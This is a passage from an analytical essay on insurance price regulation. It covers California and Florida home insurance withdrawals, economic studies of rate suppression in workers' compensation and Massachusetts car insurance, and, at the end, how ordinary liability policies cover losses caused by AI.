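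State Farm asked in June 2024 to raise homeowners' rates by 30%, and after the fires it asked for an emergency increase while the first request was pending. Lara first refused, against the advice of the department's staff. In May 2025, on a judge's recommendation, he approved 17% until a full hearing could settle the larger request, according to United Policyholders' *California approves State Farm's request for 17% premium increase for homeowners*. The next month the parent company lent the subsidiary $400 million in a form that counts as capital. The rating agency S&P still lowered the subsidiary's rating to A-, which remained high enough for mortgage lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

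The full hearing ended in March 2026 with a settlement between the department, Consumer Watchdog and State Farm, according to Law360's *California DOI, Insurer Reach Agreement In Rate Increase Hearing Proceeding* (2026). Homeowners kept paying the 17% increase, but State Farm had to refund nearly two-thirds of a 15% increase it had charged condominium owners. The refund suggests that State Farm overestimated what it needed for condominiums, although parties settle for many reasons.

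### The Sustainable Insurance Strategy

In September 2023 Lara offered insurers a trade, the Sustainable Insurance Strategy. Under regulations that took effect around the start of 2025, an insurer may base its wildfire charge on a catastrophe model that the Department of Insurance has reviewed, and may include the net cost of reinsurance in its rates. In return it must sell more insurance in areas that the state calls distressed, where wildfire risk is high and private cover is scarce. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Department of Insurance expands coverage for Californians who need it most*, the department said that only California requires such a commitment and that every other state already allowed these models.

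*Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026, CalMatters) lists three ways an insurer can meet its side of the bargain. It can raise its market share in distressed areas to 85% of its statewide share, so a company with 10% of the state's home insurance would cover at least 8.5% of the distressed homes. It can increase its number of policies in those areas by 5%. Or it can grow by 5% by taking customers from the FAIR Plan.

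Critics say this requirement is too easy to meet. Some companies say they already meet the 85% test, so they can use the new pricing methods without covering more houses. Consumer Watchdog's actuary, Ben Armstrong, reviewed the rate filings and found that only five of ten companies that had asked for increases under the new rules promised more policies. Those five promised a total of 12,189 policies, while insurers had requested or obtained $571 million in rate increases. The state also defines distressed areas partly by ZIP code, so a company may be able to reach its target by insuring the safest houses in a dangerous area.

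The comparison with $571 million is too harsh. If the old rates were too low, insurers would have been due part of that money without selling any new policies, and their staying in the market is worth something to existing customers. Armstrong called the count "not an exact science" because it covers promises, some without dates. The department called it incomplete and premature, but by September 2026 had not published its own figure for policies sold. The largest promises are far off. Mercury, the third-largest home insurer, promised to add more than 6,000 policies in two years and more than 38,000 "in the long-term", according to the California Department of Insurance's *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025). Even if insurers sell all 12,189 promised policies, the total will equal less than 2% of the FAIR Plan's policies.

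### California in late 2026

The California Department of Insurance approved the first filings under the Sustainable Insurance Strategy, from Mercury and CSAA, in December 2025. By July 2026 it listed eleven insurer groups that had committed to stay and grow, including Travelers, USAA and the Auto Club of Southern California. Several of the eleven are not returning insurers, since Farmers and Liberty Mutual never stopped selling in the state and MS Transverse is new to Californian home insurance. Farmers had limited itself to 9,500 new home policies a month. It has now dropped that cap and promised to market to at least 300,000 households in distressed areas, according to the department's *California's second largest home insurer joins Sustainable Insurance Strategy* (2026).

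The two large insurers that stopped selling new policies have not fully returned. Allstate's filing was under review in early December 2026. State Farm said at the end of August that its pause continued, and then filed plans to sell new policies to owners who have made their homes more resistant to wildfire, according to Law360's *State Farm Plans Calif. Return For Fire-Hardened Homes*. In May, the state opened an enforcement case over State Farm's handling of the Los Angeles claims. It is seeking the largest penalties it has sought after a disaster this century, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California takes legal action against State Farm* (2026). State Farm replies that the state sampled 220 files and that the errors led to only about $40,000 in extra payments.

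The FAIR Plan had about 697,000 policies in June 2026, up 157% since September 2022, according to CalMatters figures in Inland News Today's *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (2026). In October it shrank for the first time on record, by a net 4,951 residential policies. That month 17,492 policies left, more than in any of the previous 16 months, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). The department partly credits the strategy. But the plan also raised its rates by an average of 29.1% in mid-October, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%* (2026), and some owners may have left because of the price, perhaps to go without insurance. One month of figures is not enough to separate these causes. California is far behind Florida in shrinking its insurer of last resort. Florida's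 Citizens has lost about six-sevenths of its policies since 2023. Florida can generally make an owner accept a comparable private offer, while California depends mostly on insurers' promises.

Lara could not run again. On 3 November 2026 voters chose Jane Kim, a former San Francisco supervisor endorsed by Senator Bernie Sanders, over state senator Ben Allen, a fellow Democrat. Allen conceded three days later (Sumagaysay 2026, *Jane Kim declares victory in commissioner race*). Kim had 54.2% of the votes counted by mid-November and plans to review Lara's reforms (Jergler 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*).

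Kim's main proposal is a public wildfire insurer that every homeowner would have to join. Private companies would keep selling the rest of a home policy and pass the wildfire part of the premium to the state. Kim puts that part at $3 billion to $6 billion of the roughly $18 billion that Californians pay for home insurance each year, according to ABC News' *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance* (2026). The insurer would spend some of that money on fire-resistant roofs and similar work. It would still charge more for houses at higher risk, but it would not turn anyone away.

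Within seven months, insurers had paid more than $20.4 billion for the Los Angeles fires, equal to three to seven years of the fund's entire income. A public insurer would therefore need reinsurance, a large reserve or the power to borrow, and both insurers and consumer advocates have asked who would pay to start it. The federal flood insurance programme is a warning, because Congress told it to subsidise premiums for many years and it was $25 billion in debt by August 2017. If California's legislators told a public insurer to subsidise wildfire premiums, homeowners would have no private price to compare with the public one.

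The plan needs the support of the legislature and the governor. Kim will have more direct power over insurers' rates, because the commissioner approves or rejects their filings and can start to rewrite the regulations that let them use catastrophe models and charge for reinsurance.

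## Did limits on premiums drive insurers out?

Insurers withdrew from Florida and California while those states held premiums down. Hurricanes, lawsuits and wildfires were making the same customers more expensive to insure, so we can't tell from the timing alone why the insurers left. To separate the causes, economists have compared strict states with lenient ones, well-informed insurers with poorly informed ones, and neighbouring ZIP codes under different rules.

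### Strict and lenient states

In *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022) examined home insurers' rate filings from 2009 to 2019 and divided the increase each insurer received by the increase it had calculated it needed. An insurer that needs 10% and gets 5% scores 0.5, which was the median. State Farm's Florida settlement of December 2009, 14.8% against the 47.1% it had requested, would score 0.31. The economists averaged the scores by state and sorted the states into three groups. California and North Carolina were among the strictest, Virginia and South Carolina were among the most lenient, and Florida was in the middle.

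A low score could also mean that insurers pad their requests. But insurers earned lower underwriting profits in the strict states, which would be odd if they had merely asked for more than they needed. After losses, their requests also rose by similar amounts in every group of states. The economists rebuilt the measure in three other ways, one of which predicted the needed increase from past losses, and the results had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original. These tests would not detect padding that was equally common everywhere, so the ranking of states is more trustworthy than the median, which does not prove that insurers get only half of what they need.

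The economists then compared 514 ZIP codes along 11 borders between a strict state and a lenient one, where the risk of storms and fires should be nearly the same on both sides. For a standard $350,000 policy, quotes averaged 14% lower on the strict side, and from 2011 to 2020 they grew 7 percentage points less. Differences in courts, taxes and building codes could explain part of the 14%. They are less likely to explain why, after a bad year on both sides, the same insurer raised its rates 4% to 6% more on the lenient side.

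For the version in the *Journal of Finance*, Oh and colleagues added an instrumental variable, meaning a source of differences in strictness that insurers' recent losses or padded requests could not have caused. They used differences in state rules, such as whether an insurer may base rates on catastrophe models, credit scores or the cost of reinsurance. As in the border comparison, they found that insurers do not adjust rates in highly regulated states. The method works only if the rules affect rates solely through strictness. That is plausible for California, where voters passed Proposition 103 out of anger about car insurance, long before wildfire became expensive.

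Weill, who discussed the paper at a 2023 conference, found it convincing although it had "not one bullet-proof natural experiment". He thought its strength was that one explanation accounts for many separate results.

### How other states' customers pay

The same filings show that insurers respond to losses they cannot recover in strict states by raising rates in lenient ones. After a year of heavy losses elsewhere, the average insurer raised its rates in lenient states by an extra 0.94%, more than a quarter of a normal year's increase there. Only losses from strict and middling states had this effect. A wildfire in California, which is strict, therefore tends to raise premiums in Virginia, which is lenient, but not in North Carolina, which is also strict. Losses in Virginia raise premiums only in that state.

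The extra increase came from insurers that collected more than 2% of their premiums in the stricken state, which raised rates 3% to 6% more on the lenient side of a state border than on the strict side. This doesn't fit the explanation that insurers simply learned from the fire that their other houses were riskier than they had thought, because every insurer should then have raised its prices on both sides of the border.

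It is unclear why an insurer that could profitably charge Virginians more would wait for a fire in California to do so. Oh and colleagues suggest that a large loss leaves an insurer short of capital, or anxious about its next earnings report, so it values money now above the customers it will lose later. Competition is too weak to prevent the extra increase, but the increase was smaller where companies that operate in only one state hold more of the market, at 17% of a normal year's rise against 43% elsewhere.

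They estimate that, if rates keep growing at their past pace, homeowners in lenient states will pay an extra $8 billion in premiums over ten years, $2.4 billion of it because of losses in strict states. This implies that premiums in Virginia partly reflect regulation in California, which makes them a worse guide to the risk in Virginia.

This kind of cross-subsidy helps explain why insurers stay in states that strictly limit premiums. A national insurer can recover some of its losses from customers in other states, but most of the companies that dominated Florida by 2007 could not.

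### How often insurers left before 2020

Few insurers left the strict states. From 2009 to 2019, a large insurer had a 0.17% chance of leaving a given state in a given year, and a small insurer had a 0.44% chance. Strict states lost more companies than other states, but the difference came from small insurers. Insurers across the country cancelled or declined to renew 3.3% of home policies a year, and the rate in strict states was only 0.2 percentage points higher. If strictness caused the whole difference, it accounted for about 6% of the policies that insurers ended there.

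On average, premiums in the strict states were not far below what more lenient regulators would have allowed. They rose 43% from 2008 to 2019, and Oh and colleagues estimate they would have risen 56% if regulators had approved as large a share of requests as those in other states did. By that standard, the average rate in 2019 was about 8% too low. An insurer might well accept this to avoid losing car insurance customers, who often buy their home insurance from the same company. An insurer that leaves must also pay to return, and some fear that a regulator will retaliate against their other lines of business.

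The gap averaged 8% but was much larger in dangerous places. In the riskiest ZIP codes of the strict states, rates were well below expected losses. The data also stop in 2019, when Allstate and State Farm were still selling new home policies in California. Oh and colleagues noted in 2022 that insurance there seemed to be deteriorating rapidly, and they list insurer exits among the effects of strict regulation in their published abstract. An insurer may accept moderate losses for a decade and leave when they grow.

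### The winner's curse

Besides price limits, an insurer may avoid a high-risk area because it suspects that its competitors know more about the risk there. Boomhower and colleagues studied this second reason using their sample of 100,000 Californian homes, 250 from each of 400 fire-prone ZIP codes.

Suppose a group of houses looks identical to insurer B, but half have an expected loss of $200 and half of $1,000. B could charge the average, $600 (ignoring expenses). Insurer A has a better wildfire model and can tell the houses apart, so it offers the owners of the safe ones $550. B is left with the dangerous houses and loses $400 on each, on average. This is called the winner's curse, because the insurer that wins a customer tends to be the one that underestimated the risk. Once B understands this, it charges $1,000 or stops selling to the group. A can then charge the owners of the safe houses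 almost $1,000 too.

Now suppose the state limits the price to $800. If neither insurer could tell the houses apart, both would charge $600 and the limit would not matter. With its better model, A insures the safe houses for up to $800. Nobody will insure the dangerous ones, because A knows they cost more than the limit and B has to assume that any house A refused is dangerous. The limit and the gap in information together cause a withdrawal that neither would cause alone. Giving B the better model would lower the price of insuring the safe houses, but the dangerous ones would still cost more than $800 to insure.

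The prices that Boomhower and colleagues reconstructed follow this pattern. The insurer with the most detailed wildfire information raised its price roughly in step with a house's expected loss. Insurers with coarser information raised prices faster than expected losses rose, or refused to sell in the riskiest areas. When the economists simulated owners choosing among the insurers, the houses covered by poorly informed insurers had substantially higher expected losses than other houses that looked the same to those insurers. Fear of unknown risks or a high cost of capital could also make an insurer charge more, but the companies had similar credit ratings and loss ratios, so neither easily explains why their prices differed so much.

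The simulation probably overstates the winner's curse. Only about 8% of Californian customers cancel a policy in a given year, and Boomhower and colleagues suspect that most owners think about insurance only when they buy a house. A better-informed rival cannot lure away low-risk customers who never compare prices. The study also takes its estimates of each house's risk from CoreLogic, a data company. Some of the insurers studied use CoreLogic's wildfire scores to set prices, so they may look better informed than they are. CoreLogic's estimates match long-run historical losses reasonably well but agree only moderately with another forecaster's.

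A licence for an advanced wildfire model costs millions of dollars a year, and an insurer must then persuade the regulator that the resulting prices fit its own customers. A company that insures few houses near forests may find it cheaper to leave. The three insurers with the largest share of high-risk areas, including State Farm, were also among those with the most detailed pricing, so the winner's curse is a weak explanation for State Farm's decision to stop selling.

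Boomhower and colleagues found strong signs that the price limits mattered too. A large share of the 636 requests that insurers filed from 2008 to 2023 were for increases of 6.9%, just below the level that can lead to a public hearing. Prices in the riskiest areas also looked suppressed to them. They call regulation an important but "incomplete" explanation for insurers' departure.

### What happened when California banned nonrenewals

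After the fires of 2017 and 2018, insurers dropped more than 200,000 California homeowners, 61% more than in earlier years. The state's Senate Bill 824 bans nonrenewals for one year in every ZIP code that a declared emergency fire has touched and in the ZIP codes next to it. Taylor and colleagues studied the first two rounds of the ban, after the fires of 2019 and 2020. They compared ZIP codes next to a burned one, which the ban covered, with those one step further out, which it did not. Where a fire stopped depended largely on chance, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

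Insurers dropped fewer customers while the ban lasted, but at least 80% more in the following year. Before 2019, insurers statewide normally dropped 2% to 3% of customers a year, so an 80% increase would raise the rate to between 3.6% and 5.4%. One year after the ban, private insurers had 200 fewer policies in the affected areas and the FAIR Plan had 100 more, although Taylor and colleagues describe the overall effect on the plan as too small to discern.

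The ban also affected places it did not cover. Taylor and colleagues looked at ZIP codes that had never been under a ban but whose main insurers had many customers in places that had. In those ZIP codes, these insurers kept more of their existing customers but stopped taking new ones, and the FAIR Plan grew sharply. An insurer has a reason to be careful about accepting a house if it won't be allowed to drop it the following year.

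These results show that insurers wanted to drop many customers at the prices they could charge. An insurer free to charge the full cost of insuring a house has less reason to drop it, so the pattern fits the view that price limits caused the nonrenewals. But the law changed only the right to drop customers, not prices. An insurer with too many houses in one valley would have done much the same, waiting out the year and then dropping customers.

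### The case against blaming price limits

Home insurers in California made underwriting profits from 2019 to 2023, meaning that premiums more than covered claims and expenses. During those years they dropped customers, and two of the largest stopped selling new policies. The insurers' accounts for that period do not show that the state was forcing them to sell at a loss.

Insurers can profit for five years while charging too little if large losses are rare. The fires of 2017 and 2018 wiped out several earlier years of modest profit, according to Boomhower and colleagues. By July 2025, the Los Angeles fires had cost insurers $20.4 billion, more than a year of Californian home premiums (about $18 billion). How much insurers should have set aside each year depends on how often such a disaster happens. If it happens once in 30 years, it adds $680 million a year to expected losses, or under 4%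 of premiums. If it happens once in ten, it adds $2 billion, or 11%. Five good years can easily cover the smaller amount but may not cover the larger one. Nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth, so the profits do not show whether premiums were high enough.

Insurers have also left states that do little to control prices, such as Iowa, where several companies stopped selling home insurance in 2023 after costly storms. Price limits alone cannot explain those exits. Moore (2024) argues that when the climate may be changing, past losses become a worse guide to next year's, and insurers and reinsurers that take this possibility seriously can abruptly revise their estimates of a place's risk. Prices can then jump, and insurers can fail or withdraw, without any change in the rules. In *Stop Underwriting Climate Risk Zones*, Sen, a critic of mispriced insurance, accepts that insurers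 may keep leaving high-risk areas even where prices reflect the risk.

Moore's explanation and the price limits can reinforce each other. An insurer that can set its own prices first responds to a sudden rise in its estimate of the risk by charging more, and some owners pay. California's pricing rules prevented this before 2025, so an insurer there could respond only by selling less insurance.

Insurers' retreat from Florida is harder to blame on price limits. Eastman, Kim and Zhou report that the average home premium there was $4,231 in 2022, compared with $1,544 nationally, and that premiums had grown faster than in any other state over 25 years. Yet few national insurers sell much home insurance in Florida. In *When Insurers Exit* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva found that traditional insurers were leaving the state's high-risk areas and that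 new, lower-quality insurers were appearing. They blame lax regulation for part of the resulting danger, because the government-backed mortgage companies bear much of the risk that these insurers fail.

A high price can still be below cost, and an insurer that left in the 1990s or in 2009 has to pay to come back, so some of the absence may be due to older price controls. But insurers' failures can also drive out sound companies, because the state's guaranty fund charges the surviving insurers for the claims it pays on behalf of a failed one. Suppose a failed company leaves $500 million of claims and the fund charges each survivor by market share. A company with 10% of the market owes $50 million, and would have owed only $25 million with half as many customers. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, found that well-capitalised insurers cut back in states where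 others have failed. They want to spread their business elsewhere, owe less and pay later. Florida had ten insolvencies during the last crisis, so this could account for some of the national companies' reluctance.

The guaranty-fund explanation is partly tied to the price limits. When price limits push out strong insurers, they can leave more of the market to weak ones, whose failures then scare off the remaining strong insurers.

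### Grace and Shearer on price regulation

Grace, whose paper is copyrighted by the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, argues that price regulation subsidises some customers at the expense of others, and that these subsidies break the link between price, risk and behaviour. The work of Oh and colleagues, none of whom works for an insurer, supports much of this, but their evidence on exit is weaker than Grace's history of Florida would suggest. Grace shows the number of home insurers there falling over a period that began with Hurricane Andrew and ended soon after the storms of 2004 and 2005, so price limits are only one possible cause of the decline.

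Brian Shearer argued for price regulation in 2026, partly on the basis of loss ratios. A low loss ratio means that customers get back little of what they pay, which can be a sign of excessive prices. It is a less reliable sign for catastrophes than for ordinary claims. The house that costs $7,500 to insure has an expected loss of $5,000, so its expected loss ratio at the full price is 67%, and its actual loss ratio in most years is zero. A regulator who insisted on an expected loss ratio of 80% would allow a premium of only $6,250, and the insurer would again be short.

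The worry about excessive prices has better support in work by economists who criticize price limits. Oh and colleagues found that rates in the lenient states had risen faster than expected losses. Only 6.7% of all filings asked for a decrease, and the average cut was about 2%, against an average rise of 6%. Weill thinks insurers' market power is probably substantial. In Boomhower and colleagues' data on Californian homes, another company would often have insured the home for far less, but few owners shopped around. With so little comparison shopping, removing a price limit could raise some premiums well above cost while bringing others up to it.

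Both sides have a point about access, partly because they are talking about different people. Under a strict limit, owners whose houses cost less to insure than the limit keep a cheap policy, and the rest have to rely on a public plan that may offer less cover. Without a limit, the owners of dangerous houses are more likely to get an offer, but some can't afford it, so the number of companies selling insurance doesn't measure how many people can afford to buy it. *Prospects and challenges of risk-based insurance pricing for disaster adaptation*, in *Nature Climate Change*, warns that letting prices reflect each property's risk may reduce coverage.

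### How much of the withdrawal to ascribe to price limits

No study estimates what share of the departures each cause explains, and most of the data end before the biggest withdrawals. The evidence still supports quite different answers for different places and years.

Price limits were the main reason State Farm announced in 2009 that it would leave Florida. The state had refused it any rate increase, and the company agreed to stay once it got one. But it also demanded the right to drop policies, so price was not its only concern. The limits probably pushed out other insurers in the 1990s, when the costs built into approved rates fell below estimated costs, but the shock of Hurricane Andrew makes it impossible to say how many.

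Limits on premiums seem to have played a small part in Florida's crisis of 2020 to 2023. Regulators were only moderately strict in the decade before, and private insurers obtained large increases during the crisis itself. Companies began to return after legislators changed the rules on lawsuits, though the state's control over rates stayed much the same. The cap on prices at Citizens, the public plan, did draw customers to it, but that is different from driving insurers out.

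In California, limits on premiums had a large effect from about 2019 to 2024. Insurers dropped 200,000 homeowners after the great fires, but they would have dropped about 124,000 of them at the earlier pace. Price limits, greater fire risk and the winner's curse together account for the other 76,000, or 38%. The limits probably contributed more to the halt in new sales in 2022 and 2023, because insurers could not raise prices to match higher costs and stopped selling instead. State Farm knew the risk better than most of its rivals, wanted increases far above 6.9%, and could not charge for reinsurance. But it also insured a great many houses in one state, and it had not resumed ordinary sales by late 2026, almost two years after California relaxed its pricing rules, so the old rules were probably not the only reason it withdrew.

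## Do held-down premiums make losses more likely?

Limits on premiums change which companies sell insurance, and they could do more harm if they also lead to more fires and injuries. Under the $6,000 limit, the invented house's fire-resistant roof took twenty years to pay for itself instead of five, so fewer owners would fit one. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard. Low premiums can also lead people to do more of a risky activity without being less careful. Someone who can't afford to insure a car in Boston at full cost may buy a car if other drivers pay part of the premium, which puts one more car on the road.

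AI disasters are too rare to show whether AI developers would behave the same way. Car crashes and workplace injuries happen often enough for economists to look for the effect, but most of their studies measure what insurers pay in claims. Those payments can rise because people have more accidents, because they claim more after the same accident, or because riskier customers replace safer ones. If held-down premiums only inflate claims, they give little reason to fear that cheap insurance would make AI disasters more likely.

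### Workplace insurance

Most American employers must either buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays medical bills and part of lost wages for people hurt at work, or prove they can pay such claims themselves. An insurer starts from a standard rate for the employer's trade and, except for small firms, adjusts it for the firm's own claims record. Suppose a roofing firm would pay $100,000 a year at the standard rate, but its bad record adds 20%. The firm can save $20,000 a year by improving its record to average. If the regulator holds the standard premium to $70,000, the same improvement saves only $14,000.

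Harrington and Danzon (2000), in *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, describe this weakening of the penalty and add that insurers may also do less to prevent injuries. If regulators let insurers pass on higher claims but not higher expenses, insurers may spend less on safety advice. Insurers' incentive to prevent injuries is weakest in the pools that cover employers whom insurers refuse, because the insurer that handles such a policy bears the cost of preventing an accident but shares the saving with every other insurer in the state.

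Harrington and Danzon followed 23 states and the District of Columbia from 1984 to 1990, when claim costs were rising by about 7% a year relative to payroll and regulators often allowed insurers less than they asked for. They tested whether costs grew faster in the year after a regulator had held rates down, allowing for changes in benefits and wages, national trends and lasting differences between states. Their estimate implies that if insurers asked for a 21% increase and got 10%, claim costs grew 1.8 percentage points faster the next year. Growth was 3.7 points faster where the pool for employers that insurers had refused had ten percentage points more of the market. The effect remained after Harrington and Danzon allowed for some of the safer firms having left to insure themselves.

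The result is fragile. Several of the largest states, including California, Texas and New York, lacked usable data. Harrington and Danzon left out Maine, whose market had collapsed, and their estimates weakened when they included it. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they dropped Rhode Island, but it grew when they dropped South Dakota and remained significant when they dropped both. They also acknowledge that part of the growth in losses may come from workers reporting more injuries or taking longer to return to work.

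In *Workers' Compensation Rate Regulation*, Danzon and Harrington (2001) used finer data, on individual trades in eight states from 1985 to 1991. They again found that rate suppression made claim costs grow faster, and that the effect was larger in the pools than among other employers. This fits their explanation that incentives in the pools are weak.

Injury counts give less support to the idea that held-down premiums make losses more likely. Barkume and Ruser (2001), in *Deregulating Property-Casualty Insurance Pricing*, studied states that stopped letting insurers set rates jointly and abolished prior approval. In the long run, premiums fell by 13.7% and injury rates by at most 8.2%, which is less than one injury a year per 100 workers, from a base of around eight. States that ended only joint rate-setting saw small effects. An earlier version of the work used the injury logs that federal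 law requires employers to keep, which are closer to a count of accidents than insurance claims are.

The fall in premiums is puzzling because, if regulators had been holding rates down, freeing them should have raised premiums, at least at first. Harrington and Danzon made this objection to the earlier version. Barkume and Ruser grouped states by the wording of their laws, and a strict law can keep premiums above cost as well as below it. The fall in injuries they found is therefore weak evidence about rate suppression in particular.

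Thomason, Schmidle and Burton (2001), in *Insurance Arrangements and Workplace Safety*, tested the claim using injury rates from 48 jurisdictions between 1975 and 1995. They found about 8.6 injuries per 100 workers where the state controlled rates most tightly and 8.2 to 8.3 elsewhere, but the difference nearly disappeared after they adjusted for wages, benefits and unemployment. Injuries were also no more common where regulators had squeezed insurers' margins, except in the states that had freed rates the most. They concluded that rate regulation had little effect on injuries, if any. These findings are consistent with those on claim costs if rate suppression made claims last longer and cost more without making accidents much more common.

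### Car insurance in Massachusetts

Massachusetts tried competitive pricing for car insurance in 1977. Premiums jumped, drivers complained in record numbers, and the state set prices for 30 years from 1978. It barred insurers from using age, sex or marital status and allowed nine classes of driver, compared with 217 in the industry's standard plan. It also limited how much prices could differ between groups and how fast any group's price could rise. By 2004 inexperienced drivers in Boston received an average subsidy of $520 on compulsory cover, while experienced drivers outside the city paid $26 extra.

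Derrig and Tennyson (2011), in *The Impact of Rate Regulation on Claims*, compared the cost of liability claims per insured car in Massachusetts and the other states from 1973 to 1998. They allowed for traffic, incomes, hospital costs and the minimum cover each state required. After 1978, costs in Massachusetts were about 29% higher than expected. Because this is a single state, anything else that changed there at the time could have affected the figure. The timing also fits poorly with the theory that held-down premiums raise losses. In the year-by-year estimates, costs stayed close to the expected level until 1982. The gap began to shrink after 1992, soon after the state had opened a bureau to investigate insurance fraud, although the state went on setting prices until 2008.

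Fraud probably accounts for a good part of the gap. The town of Lawrence, an exceptional case, had 141 injury claims for every 100 accidents in 2002. After the bureau began working there, the figure fell to 60 in 2004, and payments fell from $48.6 million to $19.8 million. Safer driving can't explain a drop that large in two years.

Derrig and Tennyson also compared towns within Massachusetts, using claims from 1993 to 2004. In 2005, only 19 of the 360 towns received a subsidy, and most of the others paid a little towards it. Where premiums were 10% below cost, payments for injuries to other people grew about 5 percentage points faster over two years. Claims for theft and similar losses also grew faster. But the subsidy had no measurable effect on claims for damage to other people's property or for collision damage to the driver's own car, and more crashes should have raised both. A sore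 neck is easier to invent or exaggerate than damage to a car, so people in the subsidised towns seem to have claimed more for injuries without crashing more.

The subsidies did raise the proportion of insured drivers who were high-risk in subsidised towns, for all five types of cover that Derrig and Tennyson examined. This is the best evidence in the Massachusetts data that a low price encourages risky activity. But some of these drivers may already have been driving without insurance, in which case the subsidy added no danger and gave their victims an insurer to claim from.

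Insurance Journal (2005) reported on an analysis that also blamed the regulations for encouraging claims. According to the analysis, Massachusetts had fewer fatal accidents per car and per mile than any other state, but the highest claim costs per car for injuries and property damage. Slow city traffic would produce the same pattern of many small crashes and few deaths, so the death rate alone doesn't show that drivers were careful.

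In *Incentive Effects of Community Rating in Insurance Markets*, Tennyson (2010) found that groups of Massachusetts drivers who received a subsidy later had higher claim costs, and that groups who overpaid had lower ones. These effects partly offset each other, so moving money between drivers may do less harm than holding everybody's premium down. When Massachusetts let insurers compete again, prices fell by 8.2% on average, according to Grace. Lower claim costs could explain the drop, but so could competition from the nine companies that entered the market.

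### Did high claims lead to the controls?

Regulators tend to hold premiums down when costs are climbing and voters are angry, so high claims may have caused the controls. Harrington and Danzon's method rules out the simplest form of this objection, that expensive states always have strict regulators. A cost surge lasting several years is harder to rule out. If a regulator refuses a premium increase in 1986 because costs are rising fast, and costs keep rising fast in 1987, the refusal will look like the cause even if it had no effect.

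The Massachusetts town data have a similar problem. The state capped yearly price increases, so a town with fast-rising costs would fall further below its full price and receive a larger subsidy. Derrig and Tennyson adjusted for whether a town had ever been subsidised. When they gave each town its own baseline, the estimate for injury claims was similar, but some of their other estimates became implausible.

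In *The Effects of Regulated Premium Subsidies on Insurance Costs*, Weiss, Tennyson and Regan (2010) used state data from 1980 to 1998 and found that states which systematically suppressed some or all car premiums had significantly higher claim costs and more claims. Their method allowed for how states come to choose their regulations. Derrig and Tennyson, who took each state's choice of rules as given, compared the 50 states and found no such link for ordinary rate regulation outside Massachusetts.

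Held-down premiums probably did raise claim costs for cars and workplaces. The evidence that they caused many more crashes or injuries is much weaker.

### Fireproofing and storm-proofing

Homes are harder to study because a fire-resistant roof may not be tested for decades, and there is little evidence on whether accurate premiums lead owners to protect their houses. Much probably depends on whether the insurer rewards the individual owner. If the insurer of the invented house gave a flat 5% discount for the new roof instead of the full $2,000 a year, the owner would save $375 a year and take 27 years to recover the cost.

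Where Californian insurers priced by group, an owner who fireproofed a house in a dangerous group could expect little in return. Since 2022, California has required insurers to give discounts for listed work, such as fitting vents that keep out embers. Florida requires discounts for features that help a house withstand wind. Under its planned return to California, State Farm would reward fireproofing with an offer of cover, which owners might value more than a discount if their alternative is the FAIR Plan.

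An accurate premium can also lead people to drop their cover. Mortgage lenders require insurance, so mainly owners who have paid off their loans can do this. An uninsured owner would bear the whole loss and so has a strong financial reason to fireproof, but may not have the money. Insured owners can face the same problem, since raising the premium from $6,000 to $7,500 makes the $10,000 roof a better investment but leaves them $1,500 a year less to pay for it.

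### Fairness and the buyers who respond to price

People who defend subsidised premiums often don't see insurance as an ordinary purchase. Shearer (2026), in *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility*, compares premiums to a tax that people pay to look after members of their community, and defends cross-subsidies for good purposes. The case for cross-subsidies is strongest for risk factors that customers can't change. Charging young drivers more may persuade some of them not to drive, but they can't change their age to get a lower premium. Massachusetts stopped using age to set premiums and kept modest surcharges for drivers' own accidents.

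A state can also help people without holding down premiums. Suppose the insurer charges the owner of the example house the full $7,500, and the state pays the owner a fixed $1,500. The owner is no worse off than under the $6,000 limit, but still saves $2,000 a year by fitting the roof, as long as the payment doesn't change afterwards. The premium still reflects the risk, and the cost of the help appears in the state's budget, which may be one reason politicians prefer price limits.

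Large firms should respond to price more than households do. They can employ people to compare the cost of a safety measure with the premium it saves, and their premiums depend more closely on their own claims. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, reasoned that more generous benefits for injured workers should raise injury rates less in such firms, because they pay for more of the extra claims themselves. Harrington and Danzon cite several studies suggesting that basing premiums on a firm's own claims encourages employers to control costs. But firms can also respond to higher premiums by going without insurance where the law lets them. In Texas, where workers' compensation coverage is voluntary, Cabral, Cui and Dworsky found that a 1% higher premium reduces coverage by about 0.3%.

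A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, is a large firm with staff who can do these sums. Judging by workplace insurance, it should respond to an accurate premium more than a homeowner would, and so lose more of its incentive to be careful if the premium is too low. But its claims record would be a poor guide to the right premium. A roofing firm has enough falls in a few years for an insurer to tell whether it is careful, whereas a developer that has never caused a disaster may be safe or just lucky. The insurer would have to base the premium on the developer's precautions instead, and none of these studies shows that insurers can judge those well enough to make developers safer.

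## Who insures losses caused by AI today?

Ordinary business policies cover most AI losses, but their premiums include nothing for AI, and many insurers have begun to exclude these losses. Hardly any insurer sets a premium by examining how carefully a company uses AI.

### Cover that nobody priced

A business typically holds several liability policies. General liability insurance pays for injuries and property damage, errors and omissions insurance for bad advice or faulty services, employment practices insurance for discrimination, and cyber insurance for hacking and leaked data. Insurers wrote most of the wording before generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, came into common use. Unless the wording excludes AI, the policy pays for a loss that AI caused as it would for any other. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out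 of AI?*

Which policy pays depends on what the victim sues for. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, puts self-driving car accidents under general or product liability insurance. It puts discrimination by a hiring tool under employment practices insurance or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers lawsuits against a company's leaders.

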